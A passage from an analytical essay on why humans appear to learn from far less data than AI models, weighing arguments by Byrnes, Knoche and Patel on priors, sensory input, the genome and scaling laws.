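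Yet Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000, while Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years". They disagree about the missing science. Byrnes thinks it is simple, and that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take no more than about 30 person-years of research. Bouchard sees no reason to expect the discovery soon or suddenly. That would be a good argument for uncertainty but a poor one for odds of 1,000 to one, because a person who has no idea when a problem will be solved can't be nearly sure that it won't be solved within seven years.

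Some of Byrnes's readers lean towards Bouchard. One commented that neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, so it would be a relief if language models failed. Another replied that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable. A run of $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations cost about $200,000 in 2025. Leaving language models aside, this commenter thought cheap compute could justify at most about a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years. So the inefficiency of current AI is compatible with almost any arrival date for AGI.

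### Whether the brain shows which route comes first

The brain's existence proves that a very efficient general learner is possible, but not that engineers will build one before they build an inefficient system that does the same work. People had long shown that a brain can reach the top in chess after one lifetime of games, yet the first machine to beat a world champion in a match, IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, was nothing like a brain. Cotra notes that most people count it as a conventional program, although it used thousands of master games to tune the weights in its scoring of positions. Byrnes could fairly object that chess is narrow and that brute force fails on general tasks, but this repeats his claim about language models, which the existence of the brain doesn't support.

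Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, the first AGI might not learn as efficiently as a person. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that early versions of a new method would be weaker, and that developers would combine them with language models and run them on huge clusters. Byrnes had already argued that a brain-like system can't borrow human knowledge through imitation, so it would do little of note until it was close to human level. The commenter asks why developers couldn't add the imitation themselves. This objection seems right, because a company with a half-working new algorithm and a large language model would surely try them together. In 2023, Byrnes himself thought the most likely way for his hardware estimate to fail was that researchers would miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with scale.

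A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, suspects that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does and that language models lack counterparts to the brain's other regions. If so, AGI would be a language model with "extra stuff stapled" to it, and it might need as much pretraining data as today's models.

### What the view predicts, and the results of 2026

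On this view, language models will keep failing at long, open-ended projects however much their developers spend on data. The breakthrough will come from researchers working with small models, and the resulting system will learn a trade without anyone preparing a dataset for it. Byrnes expects the new approach to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence in at most about two years. A language model that founded and ran a billion-dollar company without help would prove him wrong.

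The evidence so far includes no such company, but mathematical results from 2026 have already weakened the stronger claims about present methods. In November 2025, Bouchard wrote that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and compute would change that. The proof of VP ≠ VNP alone refutes this. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that an idea can stay hidden for a long time despite a large reward for finding it. AI then helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026. His point still holds, but he had also predicted that language models would remain research aids comparable to search engines and code editors, and that no longer describes their role in mathematics.

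His more careful position is harder to refute. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes (2026) discusses the AI mathematics of the months before those proofs. He argues that models absorb the concepts people have built up over centuries and that reinforcement learning then adjusts how they use them. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the pretrained model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It will succeed once in $10^{20}$ attempts, or effectively never. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95 percent per step, the model will succeed in about 36 percent of attempts without learning any fundamentally new way of reasoning.

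Byrnes contrasts this with a teenager who starts with a first course in number theory and, years later, understands the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Her later notes would baffle her younger self, whereas mathematicians could follow the AI results using concepts they already had or could find in textbooks. Reinforcement learning can build deep knowledge from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did for chess and Go within 72 hours, but he sees nothing like that in language models. He still believes that language models will never manage a certain kind of sustained figuring-out, though he says he is stating this opinion without defending it.

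The new proofs show that imitation does not limit a system to results people already know, though it might still limit it to concepts they already have. The test for Benson-Tilsen's objection is whether mathematicians adopt an idea from the proofs and use it on other problems, which will take longer to establish than whether the proofs are correct.

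## The view that most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons

Both forecasts so far start from the premise that people learn far faster than machines. In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026), Samuel Knoche says he thinks most of this difference comes from comparing learners in very different positions. People bring years of experience to a new task, while a neural network often starts from random weights. Many models are also far smaller than a brain, and text has been so plentiful that developers have had little reason to use it sparingly. Knoche expects developers to close most of the remaining gap by using known methods and more compute.

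### Seven proposed causes

Knoche gives no fixed share to each cause, because the shares change with the comparison.

| Proposed cause | Knoche's argument | Kind of efficiency it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Head start | Evolution and childhood give people strong expectations about the world. | Pretraining and adaptation |
| Rich representations | A model that already has the right concepts can learn a new notation from one example. | In-session, and to some extent adaptation |
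| Model-based reinforcement learning | Brains probably practise inside a world model, and language models are not yet trained that way. | Adaptation |
| Unused data-saving methods | New text was cheaper than squeezing more out of old text. | Pretraining |
| Learning rule | The brain's rule is unlikely to be much better than the one neural networks use. | Pretraining and adaptation, but only slightly |
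| Innate rewards | Drives such as curiosity direct people towards useful experience. | Pretraining and adaptation |
| Size | Larger networks generally need less data, and the brain is very large. | Mainly pretraining |

Each cause's share of the gap is different for self-driving cars. Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulators, so the lack of a world model can't be why those systems need so much data. Knoche attributes that need mainly to the limits of the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if nothing else needed the space. A typical server for a frontier language model has about 70 times as much memory. A network small enough to fit in the car needs more miles of driving data to compensate for its size.

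One commenter on the post adds another cause of the gap, which is that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a model in pretraining learns from text that other people wrote.

### A video game without its familiar cues

The most direct evidence for the head start comes from an experiment on people. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew the game in several versions, removing different visual cues but keeping the same rules and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and didn't tell them the goal. The table gives the players' averages.

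| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, but no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
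| All these kinds of cue removed | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys slowed players less, to about three minutes. With all the visual cues gone, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Since the people who gave up presumably found it hardest, the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

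The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent that started without this knowledge and earned extra reward for exploring. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one, which took it about four million actions. Removing the cues about meaning, objects and usable surfaces made no significant difference. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions, probably because the agent's type of network has a built-in prior to treat similar-looking things alike.

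The experiment shows that people's priors matter a great deal, but it leaves much of the gap unexplained. On the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions, and the agent needed roughly 1,300 times as many. When the researchers redrew that game to hide what things were, a second group needed 6,500 actions, which reduced the ratio to about 600. Nobody tested people on the small game with every cue removed. If removing every cue had slowed them elevenfold, as it did in the large game, the ratio would have been about 120. Prior knowledge and skills would still account for part of that remaining gap, since the players could see well, use a keyboard and expect a game to have a goal.

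The comparison also mixes two kinds of learning, since the people were doing something close to in-session learning while the agent was training a network from scratch. Comparing the people with a pretrained model would be fairer.

Priors can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made another game, with a visible princess and several hidden rewards. The 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

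A commenter on Knoche's post cites an experiment in which researchers programmed a system with human-like priors about objects, physics, agents and goals. The system then learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. As another commenter pointed out, the system did not use deep learning. The experiment supports the claim that good priors make fast learning possible, but it doesn't show how much data a neural network would need to acquire them.

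### Buying data efficiency with compute

Knoche thinks a few improvements will save both data and compute. Once developers have used them all, Knoche expects a model to get more from each example only by using more compute on it, such as by processing it again, simulating what else could have happened, or generating variations of it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far this can go in pretraining. They allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text but as much compute as they liked. Repeating the text too often or making the network too large eventually made its predictions on new text worse, because it fitted the training text too closely. They solved this with a much stronger penalty on large weights, up to 30 times the usual strength. The loss of a model with $N$ billion parameters then followed

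$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43.$$

The first term shrinks as the model grows, but the 3.43 remains however large the model gets. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters, was enough to get below 3.43. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with no limit on the number or size of the models, averaging would need 5.17 times less data than the standard recipe. When they trained one small model to imitate eight, it kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging, so most of that benefit doesn't require running all eight after training.

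They found a larger data saving when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, which tests adaptation efficiency. Repetition and averaging got better results from four billion tokens than the usual method got from 73 billion, which they estimated as a 17.5-fold saving.

Further gains in data efficiency soon require much more compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 million tokens and combined snapshots saved at different points in training. With 256 passes over the text, they matched the performance of a standard recipe with about 12 times as much data. Increasing this to 960 passes, nearly four times as much training, raised the factor by less than 8 percent, to 12.9. Results like these support Knoche's claim that compute can replace data, but a factor of 13 covers only about one of the five powers of ten in the headline gap.

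Knoche's main example of a method that saves both data and compute has not held up. The method trains a network on the changing patterns of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow a fixed rule, before the network sees any text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced the benefit but found that it disappeared with better-chosen random starting weights. At equal compute, the method never led to better text prediction than training on text alone. With extra compute, it helped when there were 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not when there were a billion. This fits Knoche's broader claim fairly well, because the method saved data only when it used extra compute.

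### Training AGI on a gaming PC

Knoche concludes from this that training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best consumer graphics card can provide. Governments that want to control AGI by regulating large data centres would therefore still have something to regulate. He is much less sure how much compute it would take to run a finished AGI, which might fit on a gaming PC. But he doubts that it could improve itself much there, because substantial further learning would need far more compute.

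Knoche disputes Byrnes's estimate of one gaming card, but Byrnes replied in the comments that the estimate rests mainly on how much calculation the brain does, not on sample efficiency. Knoche could therefore explain the whole data gap without refuting the estimate. The experiments on improving data efficiency don't settle the matter either, because they measure what known methods require and Byrnes is talking about a method nobody has found. Knoche admits that he may be "lacking imagination" about what other algorithms are possible.

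### Whether replay counts as data

Some game-playing systems, such as EfficientZero and Dreamer, need little real play because they reuse old experience or practise inside a world model. Knoche treats them as evidence that deep learning can be sample efficient. Byrnes thinks they are weak evidence of how machines compare with people. His example is AlphaZero, which played 40 million training games against itself. He would find it interesting if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", but he would still consider the 40 million games important for understanding how it learns. A person who replays a memory or imagines a chess game is mostly not attending to anything else, so replay replaces new experience rather than adding to the total.

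Whether repeats count greatly changes the comparison. In the run with 256 passes over 100 million tokens, the models learned from less distinct text than an 18-year-old has taken in, but if every repeat counts, they processed 25.6 billion tokens, roughly 100 times as much as the 18-year-old.

People replay experience too, but they don't have time to replay much of it at normal speed. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and replayed memories for the other eight would add only 50% to their total hours of experience. The brain could match the machines' repetition only by replaying experience unconsciously and much faster than it happened. One commenter thinks this is likely, but Byrnes finds it implausible.

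Each way of counting suits a different purpose. A company with records of only 50 similar court cases needs a model that can learn from those 50, and doesn't much care how often the model goes over them. So forecasts of how much data the first AGI will need should count only real experience. But Byrnes is right that a system that needs 100 times as much practice on the same material has not been shown to learn as well as the brain does.

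### Whether the gap dissolves

Byrnes also asked for a comparison that gives the machine as much prior learning as a person. He pointed out that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, add 30 hours of driving and get a competent driver, which would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Knoche agreed that a few ideas are still missing, especially about training world models whose knowledge carries over to new situations. He gave a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Even if he is right, that system would have learned only to drive, while Byrnes had asked about one that learns driving quickly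 because of everything else it has learned.

Patel accepts that a teenager's earlier life should count, but says Waymo and Tesla have still needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A rough check gives a wider range. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, driving the ten billion miles that Tesla's customers have covered with its system would take about 3,600 times as long, and driving Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles would take about 70 times as long. Miles driven are only a stand-in for training data, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Counting those would raise its ratio at least tenfold. Including the teenager's whole life therefore removes much of the gap, but how much remains depends partly on the dispute about imagined experience.

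Knoche's account explains adaptation less well. If a head start explains why people learn quickly, a model that has already read trillions of tokens shouldn't need hundreds of experts to teach it each new skill. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives robotics as another example. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one. Pretraining on text may be the wrong head start for robots, but that can't explain why models also need so many examples of office work.

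It is therefore too strong to say that the gap "dissolves". Knoche shows that several of the most dramatic ratios are unfair, but he doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes or check that together they explain the whole gap. His list of missing pieces includes world models, reward models, replay, synthetic data and continual learning (learning that continues after a model is in use). He acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated a world model general enough to train a language model for all the work it does. One commenter objected that calling this solved is like saying the Transformer was solved 20 years before anyone published it.

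### A gradual and expensive narrowing

Knoche expects no single breakthrough. As developers add the missing pieces, models should need less real data for each skill and more compute for each example. Progress would be uneven, with superhuman AI programmers arriving well before agents that remember and learn from years of work. The first AGI would come from a large data centre and might still be less sample efficient than a person.

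He doesn't think this would protect many jobs. Even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, companies could spread the cost over many copies.

A new algorithm that cut both data and compute a thousandfold would prove Knoche wrong. A long data shortage would also do so if developers spent heavily on compute to replace the missing data and never got much beyond the roughly tenfold savings of the pretraining experiments.

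## How much data a person receives and what evolution supplies

Knoche thinks a comparison between people and machines should include everything the person draws on. Counting only the words a person receives leaves out what they see, hear and touch, and whatever evolution supplied before birth. If these other inputs add up to as much as a model's training text, people may not be especially sample efficient. The inputs matter mostly for pretraining efficiency, because they concern how a newborn becomes a generally competent person.

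### What the eye sends to the brain

The best-known estimate of a child's sensory data comes from Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years running Meta's AI lab and now heads a start-up called AMI Labs. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, considered only the optic nerves, which have about a million fibres for each eye. He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or $5.8 \times 10^7$ seconds:

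$$2 \times 10^6\ \text{fibres} \times 10\ \text{bytes per second} \times 5.8 \times 10^7\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is about one petabyte. The training text for a large language model came to 20 terabytes, at ten trillion tokens of two bytes each. By these figures, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data, and passed the model's total after about 300 hours awake.

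Ten bytes a second is 80 bits a second, which is more than a fibre seems able to carry. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing them videos that imitated natural motion, then calculated how much the cells' signals revealed about the videos. Different types of cell averaged 6 to 13 bits a second. Even without noise, cells firing as often as these did could have carried only about 20 to 40 bits a second. The guinea pig's 100,000 or so fibres together sent about 875,000 bits a second, and a human eye has roughly ten times as many fibres.

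Knoche therefore redid LeCun's sum with 10 bits a second per fibre. He took the million fibres of one eye and added only 20 percent for the other, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. That makes $1.2 \times 10^7$ bits a second. A child has been awake for about $2 \times 10^8$ seconds by the age of 12, so the total is

$$1.2 \times 10^7\ \text{bits per second} \times 2 \times 10^8\ \text{seconds} = 2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits,}$$

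or 300 terabytes. For the text, Knoche used a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. If a token is four characters long, and each character adds about one bit that the preceding text didn't already give away, the corpus contains $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits. The child's eyes have sent 15 times as much.

LeCun has also lowered his figure. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) assumed one byte a second per fibre, a tenth of what he had used two years earlier, and raised his estimate of the text to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. The four-year-old is now only slightly ahead, with 110 terabytes against 90 for the text.

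None of these numbers is precise. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, cites measurements ranging from about 2 bits a second per cell in rabbit retinas shown flashing spots to 21 in guinea pigs. The comparison also depends on the size of the training corpus. The child would receive 40 times as much data as DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens contain, and three times as much as the 200 trillion at the top of Patel's range.

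### Why Patel's figure is so much lower

*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that everything a person senses from birth to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Extending Knoche's rate to age 18 and converting at four bits per token gives more than 1,000 trillion tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000 and perhaps 100,000.

Patel doesn't show the calculation, but redundancy could explain a difference of this size. Neighbouring fibres in the optic nerve carry signals from overlapping patches of the scene, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every cell as an independent channel. The scene also changes little from one second to the next, and a child sees the same kitchen thousands of times. Knoche's figure of one bit per character removes most of the redundancy from the text, but the visual figure has no comparable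 correction. His ratio of 15 therefore compares tightly compressed text with loosely compressed vision, a problem he partly concedes.

How much data a child receives depends on where in the visual system it is measured. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's internally generated activity, gives rough rates for several stages. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) gives a rate for thought, based on the game Twenty Questions. A player can think of any of about a million things within a few seconds, and identifying which one takes 20 yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits. The last column of the table shows each rate multiplied by the waking seconds to age 12, and how the result compares with the 40-trillion-token corpus.

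| Where the data is measured | Bits per second | Total by age 12, relative to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | $10^{10}$ | 12,500 times as much |
| Optic nerves, according to Knoche | $1.2 \times 10^7$ | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerve, according to *The restless brain* | $10^6$ | About the same |
| Input layer of the primary visual cortex | $10^4$ | One 80th |
| Conscious awareness | 100 or less | One 8,000th or less |
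| Thought | 10 or less | One 80,000th or less |

At four bits per token, 18 years at 10,000 bits a second would be just under a trillion tokens, and at 100 bits a second about nine billion. Patel's range is roughly what one would get by measuring the data rate somewhere between the visual cortex and awareness.

The later stages may not be the right ones to use, because a brain can discard the predictable part of a scene only once it can predict it, and learning to predict it may be much of what a baby gets out of looking. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it is full of information about how the world works. A baby may learn something about gravity from watching a bottle fall, even though an adult would learn almost nothing new.

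A comparison that counts a child's visual input should also count the machine's. Byrnes points out that frontier models train on images too, which Knoche's comparison omits. Some systems train mainly on video. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun presents as a step towards machines with common sense, learned from a million hours of it, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It is hard to compare what the model and the child have learned.

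### People born without sight or hearing

People born blind provide a more direct test. Byrnes thinks that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he says he didn't double-check this. Knoche guesses that the other senses combined might add as much data as vision does. So a person born blind misses nearly all of the usual sensory data by Byrnes's estimate, and about half by Knoche's.

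Byrnes and Patel argue that people can't owe their intelligence to the large amount of sensory data they receive, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. Neither cites a study, but developmental research mostly supports them on blindness, with a qualification about the early years.

*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* examined the vocabularies of 36 children blind from birth, with at most minimal light perception. Most blind children build up a vocabulary later than sighted children. The blind children in the study averaged 32 months of age, while a comparison group of 72 sighted children with equally large vocabularies averaged 24 months. The eight-month gap is an imperfect measure of the delay, partly because the word checklist has norms only for ages 16 to 30 months. Sight evidently helps children learn words, but if learning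 depended on the raw quantity of sensory data, children who lacked 99 percent of it should be much further behind.

Blind people also learn a good deal about things they can't perceive. In 1951 the researcher Cutsforth read out words to blind children and asked them to describe the objects. Those blind from birth mentioned visual attributes in 48 percent of their answers. Cutsforth believed that using words with no basis in the senses seriously harmed these children's thinking. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* describes later studies that softened this view, including a word-association test that found no difference between blind and sighted children. People born blind have to learn about colour largely from language, as a model trained only on text does, but they do so with only the amount of language a person encounters.

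The case of deaf people is less clear. Patel argues that those who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. They miss the speech that hearing people overhear, but a child in a signing family sees language all day, and Patel doesn't estimate how much. People born both deaf and blind would be the strongest test, since Byrnes estimates that they lack over 99.5 percent of the usual sensory data. He says they are also basically as competent as others, but without developmental evidence, that is an impression and therefore weak evidence.

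The evidence from blindness makes the petabyte a poor explanation of human sample efficiency, but some of the remaining experience may still matter a great deal. Blind children handle objects, move about and talk with people who answer them. This experience may amount to few bits, but it includes the results of their own actions. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) note in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that a system that only observes has trouble telling causes from correlations. A child who drops a cup to see what happens doesn't have that problem, but most pretraining data doesn't include the results of the model's own actions.

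### What fits in a genome

People may also learn quickly because evolution has already done much of the learning. On this argument, a newborn resembles a pretrained model, and the fair comparison is between a model's whole pretraining and hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

Whatever evolution learned about building a brain had to pass through the genome. (Culture also passes on knowledge, but a child has to learn that.) The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

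$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9\ \text{bits} \approx 775\ \text{megabytes}$$

Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each base pair. The correct figure is a quarter of that, 0.75 gigabytes, which makes his argument stronger. With the roughly five trillion parameters he assumes, a frontier model would take up 10 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Even if the genome described nothing else, it would have one bit for every 24,000 of them, so evolution can't have passed down a list of trained weights.

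Evolution is also limited in the kind of knowledge it could hand down. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science website, observes that genes don't vary with the language a person speaks, so any inherited knowledge of language must suit every language. Infants' behavior fits this account. Dupoux and colleagues cite studies in which newborns could tell apart speech sounds from many languages. Between six and 12 months, infants got better at telling apart the sounds of their own language and worse at those of others.

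A small amount of inherited information can greatly reduce the amount of data needed for learning. For example, many image-recognition networks apply the same feature detectors to every part of a picture. This takes very little code to specify, and it means the network doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately in each part. The genome is too small to store the brain's synaptic weights, but it has plenty of room for rules like this one, for the brain's overall layout, and for how its synapses change with experience.

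Dupoux and colleagues emphasise that no animal starts with a randomly connected brain. An animal's nervous system grows in a set order, and particular circuits are especially open to change during certain periods. Babies begin with blurred vision and muscles that tend to move together, which may make the world simpler while they learn the basics.

### Inherited circuits and inherited rewards

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genome's small capacity the genomic bottleneck. In his column for The Transmitter, he argues that animals inherit compact instructions for growing circuits that produce complex instinctive behavior. The genome doesn't have room to specify every connection, so the instructions have to work more like general wiring rules. He writes that no AI system can spin a web or stalk an antelope, abilities that animals owe to 500 million years of trial and error. He proposes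 that engineers impose a similar bottleneck on artificial networks, so that the networks start with useful structure and need much less training.

This account convincingly explains what animals can do with little or no learning. It explains less about how a student learns algebra, because our ancestors weren't selected for that ability. Wiring that evolved for other purposes, such as tracking objects or inferring other people's intentions, might still help. Zador doesn't say in his column how much of the human advantage would come from such wiring.

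According to Knoche's summary, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone hypothesises that evolution's main contribution is the reward functions encoded in the genome. These are built-in signals, such as hunger, pain, curiosity and social approval, that determine what a person's learning is directed towards. Patel, who interviewed Marblestone, thinks something like this is more likely than inherited weights. In his view, evolution found good settings and loss functions, but each person still has to train the connections during life.

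A reward can save data by directing attention. Suppose that an adult says "cup" in a room with 20 objects. A child who looks around at random has 20 candidates for the word's meaning. A child who likes to look where adults look may have only one or two. Dupoux and colleagues give pointing, direct gaze and tone of voice as examples of signals that mark something as worth learning. (If this is right, missing such visual cues might be one reason why blind children's vocabularies start late.)

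The best experimental evidence that Knoche cites for the hypothesis concerns curiosity. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that a program acting at random hardly ever finds one. DeepMind's Agent57, which earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score in that game and in the 56 others in a well-known set. But a high score doesn't mean that it learned from little play. Dubey and colleagues' curiosity-driven agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did. Curiosity alone doesn't make a learner as efficient as a person, though human rewards include much more than curiosity. Byrnes has written a lot about the design of reward functions but doubts that they explain most of the gap. He expects the answer to lie in the learning algorithm.

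### Whether engineers must repeat evolution's search

Dupoux and colleagues describe evolution as an outer loop around individual learning. In the inner loop, an animal learns from its surroundings during its life. In the outer loop, selection changes the inherited starting point, which they call $\phi$, according to how well the whole life went. They propose doing the same for AI:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(\text{a lifetime of learning that starts from } \phi)$$

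Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the score that the designers give each simulated life, where lower is better. Each life yields only one data point for the outer loop, so the search would need millions of lives. At $10^{24}$ operations each, the figure from Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor, a million human childhoods would take $10^{30}$ operations, about 50,000 times what GPT-4 used. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with much simpler agents and environments and gradually making them more complex, but they still think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away.

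Engineers have good reasons not to repeat evolution's search. Evolution selected for reproduction, and most of the living matter on Earth still belongs to organisms without brains, so only a tiny part of the trial and error had anything to do with intelligence. Researchers can change one component on purpose, measure the effect within days, and borrow ideas from neuroscience. Dupoux and colleagues remark that research teams already play evolution's role in AI by choosing the designs, the training data and the order of training. So anyone who counts evolution's trials as part of a person's data should also count decades of discarded experiments as part of the machine's.

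The genome's contents could be hard to find even though the genome is small. A 20-digit code is short, but guessing it could take $10^{20}$ attempts. Researchers have an easier task than someone guessing a code, because a partly correct design often partly works. Knoche expects some components, such as curiosity, to be compact enough to rediscover. He thinks that relearning the drives evolution fitted to our ancestors' particular way of life would take a lot of compute. Many of those drives, such as a taste for sugar, are presumably useless to an AI.

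The first system to qualify as AGI by its output probably doesn't need what evolution gave people. The models that produced the proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 had no inherited instincts, and their developers made up for this with data. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need some equivalent of what a newborn starts with. Engineers can probably get it without simulating millions of lives, but the size of the genome and the evidence from blind people don't show how long that will take.

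## Whether larger models would close the gap

The human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses. The companies behind the leading AI models don't publish parameter counts, but *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes about five trillion, and Knoche uses a rumoured ten trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times as large as these models. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same loss, so size might explain much of the human advantage in pretraining efficiency. If so, developers could close that part of the gap by building larger models.

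Knoche adds a reason why brains and models would have ended up so different. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more training text. An animal's lifespan limits its data, but evolution could keep adding synapses as long as the animal found enough food to run them.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

The usual way to estimate what size can save is a formula from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. The researchers trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

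$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, since no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

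Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so at a fixed budget a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. The Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier models such as GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained on four times the data. It used the same compute and did better on a wide range of tests.

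The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that margins of error as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 training runs. They then recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse.

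| Constant | 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406 | 482 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.37 |

### What unlimited parameters would save

Suppose a developer has trained a model of the best size for its compute and now wants the same loss from as little data as possible, however large the model has to be. At the best size, moving a little compute from parameters to data or back makes no difference to the loss. With compute proportional to $N \times D$, this means that

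$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The two terms together therefore come to $(1 + \beta/\alpha)$ times the data term. With unlimited parameters the size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to fill the whole of that space. The smaller amount of data, $D'$, satisfies

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

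The saving is 8.5 times with the 2022 constants and 7.1 times with the corrected ones. Patel, who makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, rounds it to ten. For a model 20 times as large, which is about the size of the brain by Patel's figures, the saving would be only a little over four times. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether", because a factor of ten is tiny next to a gap of thousands or millions.

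Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true of small changes, but some larger ones would change it. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would be $2^{1/\beta}$, which reaches 100,000 when $\beta$ is about 0.06. The fitted exponents are roughly five times that, so Patel's conclusion holds for the Chinchilla law, but it depends on their measured values.

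### Overtrained models

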